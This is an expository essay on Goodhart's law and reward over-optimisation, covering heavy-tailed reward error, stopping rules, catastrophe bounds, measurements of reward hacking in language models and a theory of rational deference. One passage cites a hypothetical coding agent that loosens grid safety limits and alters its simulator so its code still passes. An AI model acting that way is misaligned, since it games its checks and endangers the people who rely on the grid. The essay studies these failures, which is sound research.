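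Suppose the reference policy produces an answer that scores above t once in every t³ answers. A new policy scores above 1,000 on 1 per cent of its answers, up from one in a billion, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 15, and its divergence is only about 0.15. A second policy scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, which raises its average by the same 15 with a divergence of only about 0.0003. The same gain therefore takes less divergence when it comes from rarer, more extreme answers. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, multiplied by how often the new policy gives it, and under a heavy tail the logarithm grows too slowly to make up for the falling frequency. If scores were standard normal, scoring above 1,000 on 1 per cent of answers would mean a divergence of about 5,000.

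Nearly every answer is the same as before under both policies, so a user who sampled a few hundred answers from the second policy would probably notice no change.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would both grow large, which leaves room for real improvement. They also prove that if worth and error are independent and light-tailed, and worth has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises expected worth without limit. The problem can also arise without this penalty. When they instead keep only answers above a threshold and raise it, expected worth returns to the average if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed and grows without limit if the error is sufficiently light-tailed, again provided that error and worth are independent.

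One remedy is to cap the scores, but this can introduce its own error. For example, financial returns really are heavy-tailed, and a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to take huge losses into account. Another remedy is to limit how much more likely any single action may become. According to the post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, this still gives positive utility under heavy-tailed error.

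### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the fragments of text language models process) with each model, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The chatbot's sequences had roughly normal scores. So did the random sequences on the smaller model, but the evidence for them on Starling was ambiguous. The team also ran an automated search for sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that a policy producing it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chatbot by 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

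This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models on ordinary text, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. It does not explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against small reward models eventually makes answers worse. That should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of worth. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because answers chosen for high error may have features that people dislike. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why training from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

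Newer measurements partly confirm this picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a model to attack a reward model with arbitrary strings of tokens, under the usual KL penalty, its scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attacked score kept rising, while the score from a second reward model, used as a check, rose and then fell. So a light tail in ordinary answers does not guarantee a light tail in the answers that training reaches. A different penalty made the tail lighter by punishing large changes in the probability of individual answers more severely, and the second score then levelled off instead of falling.

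Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail of the reward scores separately for each of 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers to each, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. These results are hard to compare with the others, because the scores lie between 0 and 1 and "heavy" means that many answers score close to the maximum. They do suggest that classifying a reward model as light-tailed or heavy-tailed overall may hide large differences between prompts. In the same study, the true quality of the highest-scoring of N answers often rose and then fell as N increased from 1 to 1,024.

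Pure selection depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so the shape of the score distribution is not quite the right thing to measure. Squaring a set of positive scores, for example, would stretch their tail without changing which answer comes top. Gui and colleagues therefore measure how the true quality of answers varies with their rank, using public data on five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt and a record of which were correct. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, failures among the top-ranked answers were rare, and all of them were in code generation. A further experiment, with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, found no clear decline in accuracy as long as the reward model could see the question. When one reward model saw only the answers, accuracy was highest at N = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at N = 256.

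### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand how much optimisation is too much, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on it. They reason that training never produces a system that fully satisfies its stated objective, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and that the objective never fully captures what the developers want. The results of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka suggest that the consequences depend on how the tail of the discrepancy between objective and goal compares with the tail of the goal. But nobody can write the goal down mathematically, so nobody knows either tail. Maier and colleagues add that for complex human preferences the discrepancy can grow in many directions that the proxy does not constrain, which makes the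 strong effect a "plausible default".

Even when people cannot write down a goal, they may be able to learn what happens to it in the tail. A person who cannot define good writing can still judge a sample of articles, and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating the N at which true quality peaks, using a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. The method relies on the paper's theorem that, as N grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. The paper states this for any bounded measure of quality, which seems too general, because quality that alternated between good and bad at ever higher ranks would produce several turns. Gui and colleagues prove a safer version, in which the curve for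 best-of-N turns no more often than the curve of quality against rank. They also used half their data to check whether the top-ranked answers were worse than average and, if so, to set a cap on N, which they tested on the other half. This warning sign reliably predicted where a cap would help.

These methods find a breaking point only within the range they sample. If a proxy goes wrong only in the top fraction δ of its scores, the effect on best-of-N is at most proportional to Nδ, so a test with a thousand answers would almost never reveal a defect in the top millionth. In one simulation, Gui and colleagues used errors with a tail just heavy enough to guarantee an eventual decline, yet quality was still rising at N = 512, the largest number they tried. They conclude that no finite set of answers can show that selecting from a larger set would be safe. Maier and colleagues are right on this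 point. The problem is worse where no independent check exists, because the people who judge the sample are then using another proxy.

Their claim about the default is weaker. A discrepancy made up of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, so having many unconstrained directions does not by itself produce a heavy tail. Measurements so far show light tails on ordinary text and few failures among top-ranked answers, although the token attacks show that training against a reward model can change this. But a light tail protects less than their argument implies, because errors that depend on the goal can do harm without a heavy tail.

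Maier and colleagues also suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. They propose these limits because the breaking point is hard to locate, but if nobody can locate it, nobody can say how early to stop or how small to make the model. Even if a limit is wise, someone has to set it by weighing the benefits lost by stopping too soon against the harm of going too far.

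These harms differ greatly between cases. In best-of-N selection, going too far is easy to undo. The company can find the limit by exceeding it, because it notices that quality has fallen and draws fewer answers next time. Maier and colleagues are concerned with systems whose failures nobody could reverse, so trial and error is not available there. Such a failure requires a system that does more than choose from a fixed set of options.

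## Models in which the optimiser acts on the world

A system that moves resources around, or follows a plan over many steps, can leave the world worse than if nobody had switched it on, even if what people want never changes and the system has no influence over the people who judge it. If a system only picks from a fixed list, it may still choose badly, but its choice doesn't change the other options.

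### What it takes to do worse than nothing

It is surprisingly hard to construct a simple case in which optimising a proxy is worse than not optimising at all. The optimiser has to face a trade-off as well as independent random error, because in the models of selection such error alone at worst returned the expected goal to the average.

A proxy is safe for a decision if the decision affects the goal only through the proxy. In an old story about Soviet planning, planners judged nail factories by the number of nails they made, and the factories produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Suppose the nails' economic value depends on their number, size and strength. A manager can safely use the number of nails to decide how many machines to run, because extra machines affect value only through the number. But the number is a bad guide to choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more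 nails and also makes them smaller.

Even the mould does not guarantee harm. If someone had picked the mould at random, the nails would be as likely to be too big as too small, and shrinking them would help about as often as it hurt. Harm becomes reliable when the factory starts from a Pareto-optimal point, where nobody can improve any quality of the nails without making another worse. Real organisations are often close to such a point, because people quickly agree to changes that have no drawback and spend their time arguing about the others. From there, the factory can make more nails only by making them smaller or weaker. This may still be worthwhile for a while, for example if the factory is run by perfectionists and makes too few nails, but continued pressure to make more will push the factory past the best compromise.

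### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about this kind of trade-off. Its model, which Neth later criticised, has limited resources and a minimum value for each attribute. The main result, which concerns how bad the outcome can get, assumes that G is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises, and that M is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes. It also assumes that the machine changes the world gradually and eventually brings M as close as possible to its highest value, by whatever route.

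The theorem also needs Compactness, the condition that, for any level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have G of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is dangerous. Dangerous here means that, for any level u, however low, and any omitted attribute, optimising M will end with G at or below u if the floor of that attribute is low enough.

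The proof that Compactness implies danger starts with the set of possible states with G of at least u. This set is closed and bounded, so one of its states has the highest M. From that state, the machine can give up a little of the omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase an included one. This raises M, so the new state must have G below u. A machine that keeps raising M will eventually exceed the highest M in the set, and after that it cannot return to a state with G above u without lowering M.

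A version of the earlier two-attribute example shows the process. Let x be a reader's engagement with the recommender and y the reader's well-being, with G = x + y, M = x and 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. This time y can fall below zero. Starting from 3 of each, an optimiser that wastes nothing passes through these states:

| Engagement x (the proxy) | Well-being y | Goal G |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
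| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.30 | −1.73 | 2.57 |
| 4.32 | −5.23 | −0.91 |

The first step uses spare resources, so it raises x without reducing y. After that, each increase in x requires a larger reduction in y than the one before, and the last increase, of 0.02, lowers y by 3.5. Since x can approach 4.322 but never reach it, the optimiser can always increase x by lowering y further. The harm is unbounded only because y no longer has a lower bound, and Neth objected to this dependence.

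Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a content service with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is to maximise their sum, but their squares can add up to at most 100. Whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy, the total eventually falls below its starting value. The damage is moderate if no attribute can go below zero, because maximising the sum of two attributes then leaves a total of 14.1, compared with a best possible total of 20.

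### Updating the proxy

One remedy is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute at its present level. M and G then rise and fall together. This is difficult because the machine would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the amount G would rise if a small quantity of the resource were put into that attribute. At regular intervals, a person gives the machine a new proxy made up of the attributes that are then most sensitive. Near the current state, any resources the machine moves go from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones, so G rises.

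In the example, suppose engagement has reached 4 and well-being has fallen to 2. A unit of resource produces four times as much well-being as engagement at this point, so the person switches the proxy to well-being. The machine raises well-being while engagement falls, and G rises from 6 towards its maximum of 6.64. If the person does not intervene until well-being reaches 4, engagement will have fallen to 2 and G will be back at 6.

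The remedy depends heavily on timing. The machine must not change the world faster than the person can respond, and it must not hinder the person from changing the proxy. A machine that would destroy a great deal of one attribute for a trace of another is safe only if the person switches it off at once. The machine must also be efficient, meaning that it gives something up only to gain something it is aiming for. Under these conditions, progress is guaranteed only until too many attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. Combining the two remedies does better. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the others fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. Both versions need someone who can rank the sensitivities, so Neth's objection about how much that person must know applies to both.

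### Why the best path for the proxy turns away

In the omitted-attributes model, the machine can move the world in any direction the resource constraint allows. Many machines face a more structured problem, usually modelled as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. A discount factor reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and its value is the expected sum of the discounted rewards from following it.

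*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to explain over-optimisation in such processes. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. A policy's value is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and a policy has a higher value the further it lies in that direction. The goal and the proxy are reward functions with different directions.

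While the point is inside the shape, training can move it straight along the proxy's direction, which also improves the goal if the angle between the two is below 90 degrees, as in Fronsdal's model. When the point hits a wall, it has to slide along it, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the goal. The path may meet many walls, and the goal may start to fall at any of them. After each turn, the proxy gains less per unit of distance, so later stretches are more likely to lower the goal.

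In a simplified example, a reader has six hours a week for careful reports, which take an hour each, and flattering columns, which take half an hour each. The proxy M is the number of pieces the reader finishes each week, and the goal G is the number of reports. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise M is to add reports and columns equally, until four of each fill the six hours. After that, replacing one report with two columns raises M by one and lowers G by one. The path ends at twelve columns and no reports.

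Karwowski and colleagues tested how often increasing the optimisation pressure on a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward. They used mazes, walks along a cliff edge, branching trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states, and made the proxies by blending the true reward with a second, randomly chosen one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That figure includes drops of any size and depends on the mixture of small problems and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate for real systems. The results do show that optimising an imperfect proxy often causes no such drop, even at full pressure.

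Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set a much stricter standard in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if changing the policy to raise the proxy's expected value never lowers the expected value of the true reward. They prove that if a machine can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two treats all policies alike. Suppose someone wants a robot to clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and values each equally, but rewards it only for the first two. This proxy is unhackable if the robot always follows a fixed list of rooms, but hackable if the robot can also choose rooms at random. Always cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the goal, whereas always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and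 1.5 on the goal. One such pair of policies makes the proxy hackable even if training would never move from the better policy to the worse one, and the experiments suggest that it often would not.

### Stopping before the turn

The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer does not know the goal but is confident that its direction lies within an angle θ of the proxy's. Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. Training further would reduce performance on some goal within the angle. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking during training, stopping at this threshold gives the best guaranteed result of any point on the path.

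In the reading example, the angle between goal and proxy is 45 degrees and the proxy's direction has length √2, so the limit is 1. The proxy gains about 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, which is below the limit, so training stops at four reports and four columns. If the designer had wrongly believed the angle was at most 15 degrees, the limit would have been 0.37, and training would have continued until no reports were left.

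In the experiments the rule prevented the drop every time, but it lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind and size of problem. It loses reward because it stops as soon as the reward under any goal within the angle might fall, although the reward under most of them, perhaps including the true one, would still rise. The loss is smaller when θ is small. Because of this loss, Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule where avoiding the drop is essential. The rule also has to be approximated, because the number of corners of the shape grows exponentially with the number of states. The designer could estimate θ by checking the true reward, for example through expert judgement, so the rule suits cases where trustworthy judgement is available but too expensive to use throughout.

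### When a capable agent causes catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy value. The proxy is "consequentialist", meaning it scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.

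The paper defines an outcome as catastrophic if its value is below a threshold t, which lies between two reference values. The contemporary value is the best that a policy can achieve without using any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. Such a policy is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, and the paper interprets the contemporary value as the designer's position before deploying any AI. The primordial value is the best that can be achieved by a capable agent optimising a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. Such an agent is far more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world to pursue an arbitrary target.

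Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy objective rewards few outages and good results in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. This makes a large blackout much more likely. An agent that acted at random would have done little harm, because it would struggle to get any change accepted. The designer could forbid this trick once someone had noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

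The theorem gives the minimum information that the proxy must contain about the goal if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

I(G; M) ≥ (1/p) · D(t ‖ b).

I(G; M) is the mutual information between goal and proxy, which is a lower bound on how many bits the designer must supply. D is the KL divergence between a coin toss that lands heads with probability t and one that lands heads with probability b, where b is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. An agent that aims for a particular outcome can achieve it in some environments but not others, and p is its average chance of success across environments for the easiest outcome.

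A simple case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose p is one in a thousand, each outcome is randomly given one of a thousand labels, and the environment allows only outcomes with one particular label. The designer does not know which label it will be, so the outcome with the highest proxy score under each label has to be acceptable. Ensuring this for one label takes about D bits, so ensuring it for all of them takes about a thousand times D.

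The same paper has a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now has to stay close to the best uninformed policies, and a parameter λ sets the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value, provided that some of those starting policies may turn out better than others. The right amount of capability is therefore useful, even though too much is catastrophic. But the theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable proxy and pressure, or that the proxy a designer already has would be useful at any pressure.

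### Which assumptions carry the catastrophe result

The bound depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If t = 0.5 and b = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot but feasible. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. However, D depends on how hard it is to pick out an acceptable outcome, which may take far fewer bits than describing one in full. For D itself to reach terabytes, acceptable outcomes would have to be almost unimaginably rare.

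The basic theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Human preferences violate this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. A second version of the theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, assuming independence only between groups, and replacing p with the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. This claim matters because if a group contained a billion outcomes, each attainable one time in a billion independently of the others, the agent could reach the group about 63 per cent of the time, and the factor 1/p would shrink from a billion to 1.6.

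Another assumption is that arbitrary optimised outcomes are much worse than the present. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has a closely related model without this assumption. Its policy also chooses among many options with limited information about their worth, but an option about which nobody has any information is on average as good as the base policy's usual choice. Optimising an uninformed proxy then achieves nothing and does no harm. Catastrophe therefore requires that the world is already much better than a randomly chosen target would make it, just as the nail factory had to be well run already for the proxy to do reliable damage. This seems a reasonable assumption for a society with functioning power grids, but it is less obvious for a chatbot choosing between fluent answers.

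The result also requires a fixed objective and an agent that maximises it exactly. Marklund and colleagues say that an agent that kept learning about its designer's preferences should do better, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. They also note that developers often train a system for a limited time and then deploy it unchanged, so it need not be maximising anything when people use it. The theorem is therefore best read as an argument against leaving an extremely capable agent to pursue a fixed target. It does not give the probability that any existing system will cause a catastrophe.

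### Early measurements in language models

Measuring over-optimisation in a language model requires a measure of the true goal, and asking people to rate millions of answers is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published in 2022, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, a method later researchers copied. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, while the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

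The gold score rose and then fell, along curves that were simple enough to write down. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N selection the gain was

G = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it was G = d(α − β log d), where α and β depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose its form from data with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data put off the decline, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

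*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* found that the same curve also fits methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the curve's exact formula matters less than its rise and fall.

### Measurements from 2026

In newer systems, the judge is often a language model that writes out its verdict, sometimes after some reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges to train models that write stories. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on readers' votes about human-written stories, and its verdicts matched the votes on 79 per cent of new pairs of stories. They then trained smaller judges on the gold judge's verdicts, used those judges to train the story-writing models, and had the gold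 judge rate the results on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess.

Over-optimisation still occurred. Writers trained by judges that gave only a verdict lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, and those trained by judges that reasoned first lost 130. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point gap means the gold judge would prefer the peak version in about two comparisons out of three. One writer fell from 803 to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose judge had received no special training.

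The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test, but in seven of eight matched settings the writers trained with them reached a lower peak. In one experiment, training with a judge that was 79.2 per cent accurate also worked better than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 per cent accurate. A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories is therefore a poor guide to what happens when another model learns to score well with it. These results do not show that reasoning caused the lower peaks, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods.

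With reasoning judges, the largest writer peaked at about step 130 of 460, a middle-sized one at about step 320, and the smallest near the end. More capable writers may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, models of two sizes peaked at almost the same divergence. The results do not strictly conflict, because training steps and divergence are different scales.

The gold judge is itself a proxy, so some of the improvement in its ratings may reflect its own biases rather than better stories. In one setting, 94 per cent of the highest-rated writer's stories began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also used a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories from writers trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the story from the writer trained by the verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, close to an even split.

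The decline is easier to trust when answers are either right or wrong. *Better Call Reward (2026)* describes a model trained on legal questions whose proxy score rose while its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01, so only an extremely tight limit on divergence could have prevented this drop.

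Tight limits can also cost a great deal. In the story experiments, loosening the restraint on the writer to a fiftieth of its strongest setting raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. How loose to go depends partly on how much people have told the proxy. Aouad and colleagues derive a rule for this from their model, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log n, K)),

where n is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. The best K therefore grows only with the logarithm of n. Doubling the achievable gain takes about the fourth power as many comparisons, for example a trillion in place of a thousand. They tested the dependence on n with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Without noise in the labels, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gain, though for the smallest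 proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. These tests reweighted or selected answers from a fixed pool, so they do not show that the rule holds when a model trains for thousands of steps.

More data of the same kind is thus a slow way to make heavier optimisation safe. Developers can also collect new judgements on the answers the model now gives and retrain the proxy on them. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, dividing a run of length d into k rounds increases the final gain in the reinforcement-learning formula by βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey, likewise reports that retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. The formula treats every new label as correct, but the labels come from people judging answers that a model has learned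 to make attractive, so the benefit depends on whether their judgement of those answers is still worth deferring to.

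## When it is rational to let another decide

Whether a judgement is worth following depends on the decisions it would be used for, so *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deference in terms of decisions. A person defers to an expert if, whatever the decision, they would rather use the expert's opinions than their own, much as they might give a relative power of attorney. The expert can be a person, a machine, one's better-informed future self or a body of evidence, as long as it supplies a probability for every statement in question. The theory starts with experts who share the deferring person's goals and differ only in their beliefs.

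Suppose a reader with probabilities π is deciding whether to rely on a critic with probabilities P. The reader knows π but is uncertain about P.

### Copying an expert's opinions

The traditional rule, called Reflection, is to adopt the expert's probabilities on learning what they are:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ,

where ρ is any set of probabilities the expert might turn out to have. If the critic thinks an article has a 70 per cent chance of being accurate, a reader who finds this out should think so too.

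Reflection fails for modest experts, who are less than certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. Suppose "the expert" means whichever of two critics is better informed, and the first critic is 80 per cent sure of being that person. If a reader assumes that the first critic is the expert, then under Reflection the reader must adopt all of that critic's opinions, including the 80 per cent. But on that assumption, the reader's probability that the first critic is the expert has to be 100 per cent. Nobody can therefore satisfy Reflection while leaving open that the expert might be modest. This is too strict, since a little self-doubt is no reason to ignore a well-informed critic.

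The usual repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that they are the expert's:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ).

The 80 per cent then becomes 100 per cent and the contradiction disappears. Dorst and colleagues object that New Reflection is too weak. Suppose an article is either accurate or inaccurate, the reader gives each an even chance, and the critic always gives 20 per cent to whichever is true. Anyone who learned the critic's opinion could work out the truth by reversing it. The critic could do the same, so the reader and the critic would agree and New Reflection holds. But if the critic had to bet one point at even odds on whether the article was accurate, the critic would always pick the wrong side and lose. The reader, choosing alone, would break even on average. New Reflection therefore allows readers to defer to a critic they know is always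 wrong.

### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues replace both rules with a condition about thresholds. The reader totally trusts the critic if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E_π[X | E_P[X] ≥ t] ≥ t.

E_π[X] is the reader's expected value for X and E_P[X] is the critic's. Under this condition, if the reader learns only that the critic's estimate of X is at least t, the reader's own estimate should be at least t. Applying the condition to −X shows that if the reader learns only that the critic's estimate is at most t, the reader's should be at most t.

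The critic who is always wrong fails this test, because a reader who hears that this critic gives an article at least an 80 per cent chance of being accurate becomes certain that it is inaccurate. A modest but useful critic passes, such as one who gives accurate articles a 90 per cent chance of being accurate and inaccurate ones 20 per cent. A reader who hears "at least 90 per cent" from this critic becomes certain that the article is accurate. Total trust allows this because certainty is above the threshold, whereas Reflection would require the reader to be exactly 90 per cent confident.

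The condition has to cover every quantity, not just the probabilities of statements. Dorst had conjectured that probabilities, including conditional ones, would be enough, but the team found a counterexample with the help of a computer. It has three possible states, to which the reader gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first state and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The critic has one of three possible opinions, and with any of them expects to gain between 0.3 and 6.9 from the bet. The reader expects to lose 0.26, and still does after hearing that the critic likes the bet, since that was certain from the start. Yet the reader and critic satisfy the condition for every probability and conditional probability.

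Most experts are worth following on some subjects only. One can restrict total trust to a single quantity, such as whether it will rain, by requiring both the threshold condition and its mirror image for that quantity. The essay *Local Trust* gives the example of a forecaster with four possible forecasts:

| Forecast of rain | How often the forecaster gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
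| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

When the forecaster says 75 per cent, it rains only 70 per cent of the time. But across all forecasts of 75 per cent or more, it rains exactly 75 per cent of the time, because the forecasts of certain rain raise the average. Total trust therefore holds, and someone who would otherwise give rain a 40 per cent chance should prefer the forecaster's probabilities for any bet on rain. They would do better still if they could hear the forecast first and read "75" as "70", so it can be rational to defer to a forecaster even when you could improve on the forecast.

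### Decisions and accuracy

The main theorem of Dorst and colleagues is that total trust holds exactly when one would hand over every decision. To prove one half of this, suppose total trust fails, so that when the critic's estimate of X is at least t, the reader's expectation of X is a, which is less than t. Let the critic choose between X and a fixed payment s, where s is between a and t and above any estimate below t that the critic might have. The critic chooses X when the estimate is at least t and takes the payment otherwise. When the critic chooses X, the reader expects to get a, which is less than s, so the reader would do better on average by taking the payment every time than by letting the critic choose.

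The other half is just as simple when there are only two options, X and Y. The critic chooses X when the critic's estimate of X − Y is at least zero. Total trust implies that the reader also expects X − Y to be at least zero in those cases, so choosing X is no worse than choosing Y. By the same reasoning, choosing Y in the remaining cases is no worse than choosing X. The critic's choices are therefore at least as good as always taking X or always taking Y, which are the reader's only options alone. The result also holds for three or more options, but the proof takes more geometry.

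Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own, by every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if everyone who uses it expects their own estimate to score better than any other particular number. Squared error is one of infinitely many such measures, some of which give far more weight to errors around a chosen threshold.

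An adviser with the better record by the usual measure can still be the wrong one to trust with every decision. An example that Dorst and colleagues credit to Richard Pettigrew again has three states. Suppose that an article has no errors in the first, an error of fact in the second and an error of omission in the third, and that the reader gives these states probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The critic always recognises an error of either kind, but gives a flawless article a 40 per cent chance of containing one. The reader expects the critic to have a lower squared error than the reader on every quantity. But if a bet costs 0.3 and pays 1 when the article has an error, the critic would always accept it, and the reader expects to lose 0.1 on it.

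Molinari's (2023) proof in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* shows why accuracy and decisions are linked. It uses Jason Konek's measure of inaccuracy, which adds up the losing bets that a set of opinions would lead someone to accept and the winning bets it would lead them to refuse, weighted by the amounts at stake. The difference in inaccuracy between reader and critic therefore comes only from bets on which they disagree. Under total trust, the reader expects to gain from the bets that only the critic would accept and to lose on those that only the critic would refuse, and so expects the critic to be more accurate.

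These proofs cover cases with finitely many possible states. Dorst and colleagues also show that trusting the critic has two requirements. First, the reader's opinions must be an average of the opinions the critic might have. Second, each of those possible opinions must be an average of what the critic would think after learning that it was their actual opinion and the other opinions they think they might have. The first requirement fails for the bet that pays 29, because the critic's possible estimates lie between 0.3 and 6.9 and so cannot average to the reader's −0.26. For single subjects, Dorst and colleagues proved the link between trust and accuracy but left the full link between trust and decisions as a conjecture.

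### The link to Goodhart's Law

The threshold condition applies directly to the earlier model of selection in which an article's worth G and the discrepancy ξ are both standard normal. Consider two critics who both observe the score M and nothing else. One reports M as the estimate of the article's worth, and the other reports M/2. For total trust about G, articles that a critic puts at t or more must be worth at least t on average. The formula for the mean of a normal distribution above a cut-off gives these averages:

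| Threshold t | Average worth when the first critic reports at least t | Average worth when the second critic reports at least t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.15 |

The first critic satisfies the condition only at thresholds up to about 0.87. As with the overconfident forecaster, at low thresholds enough articles lie far above the threshold to make up for the exaggeration, but at high thresholds too few do. The second critic satisfies the condition at every threshold, because M/2 is the expected worth of an article with score M, and an average of numbers that are all at least t is also at least t.

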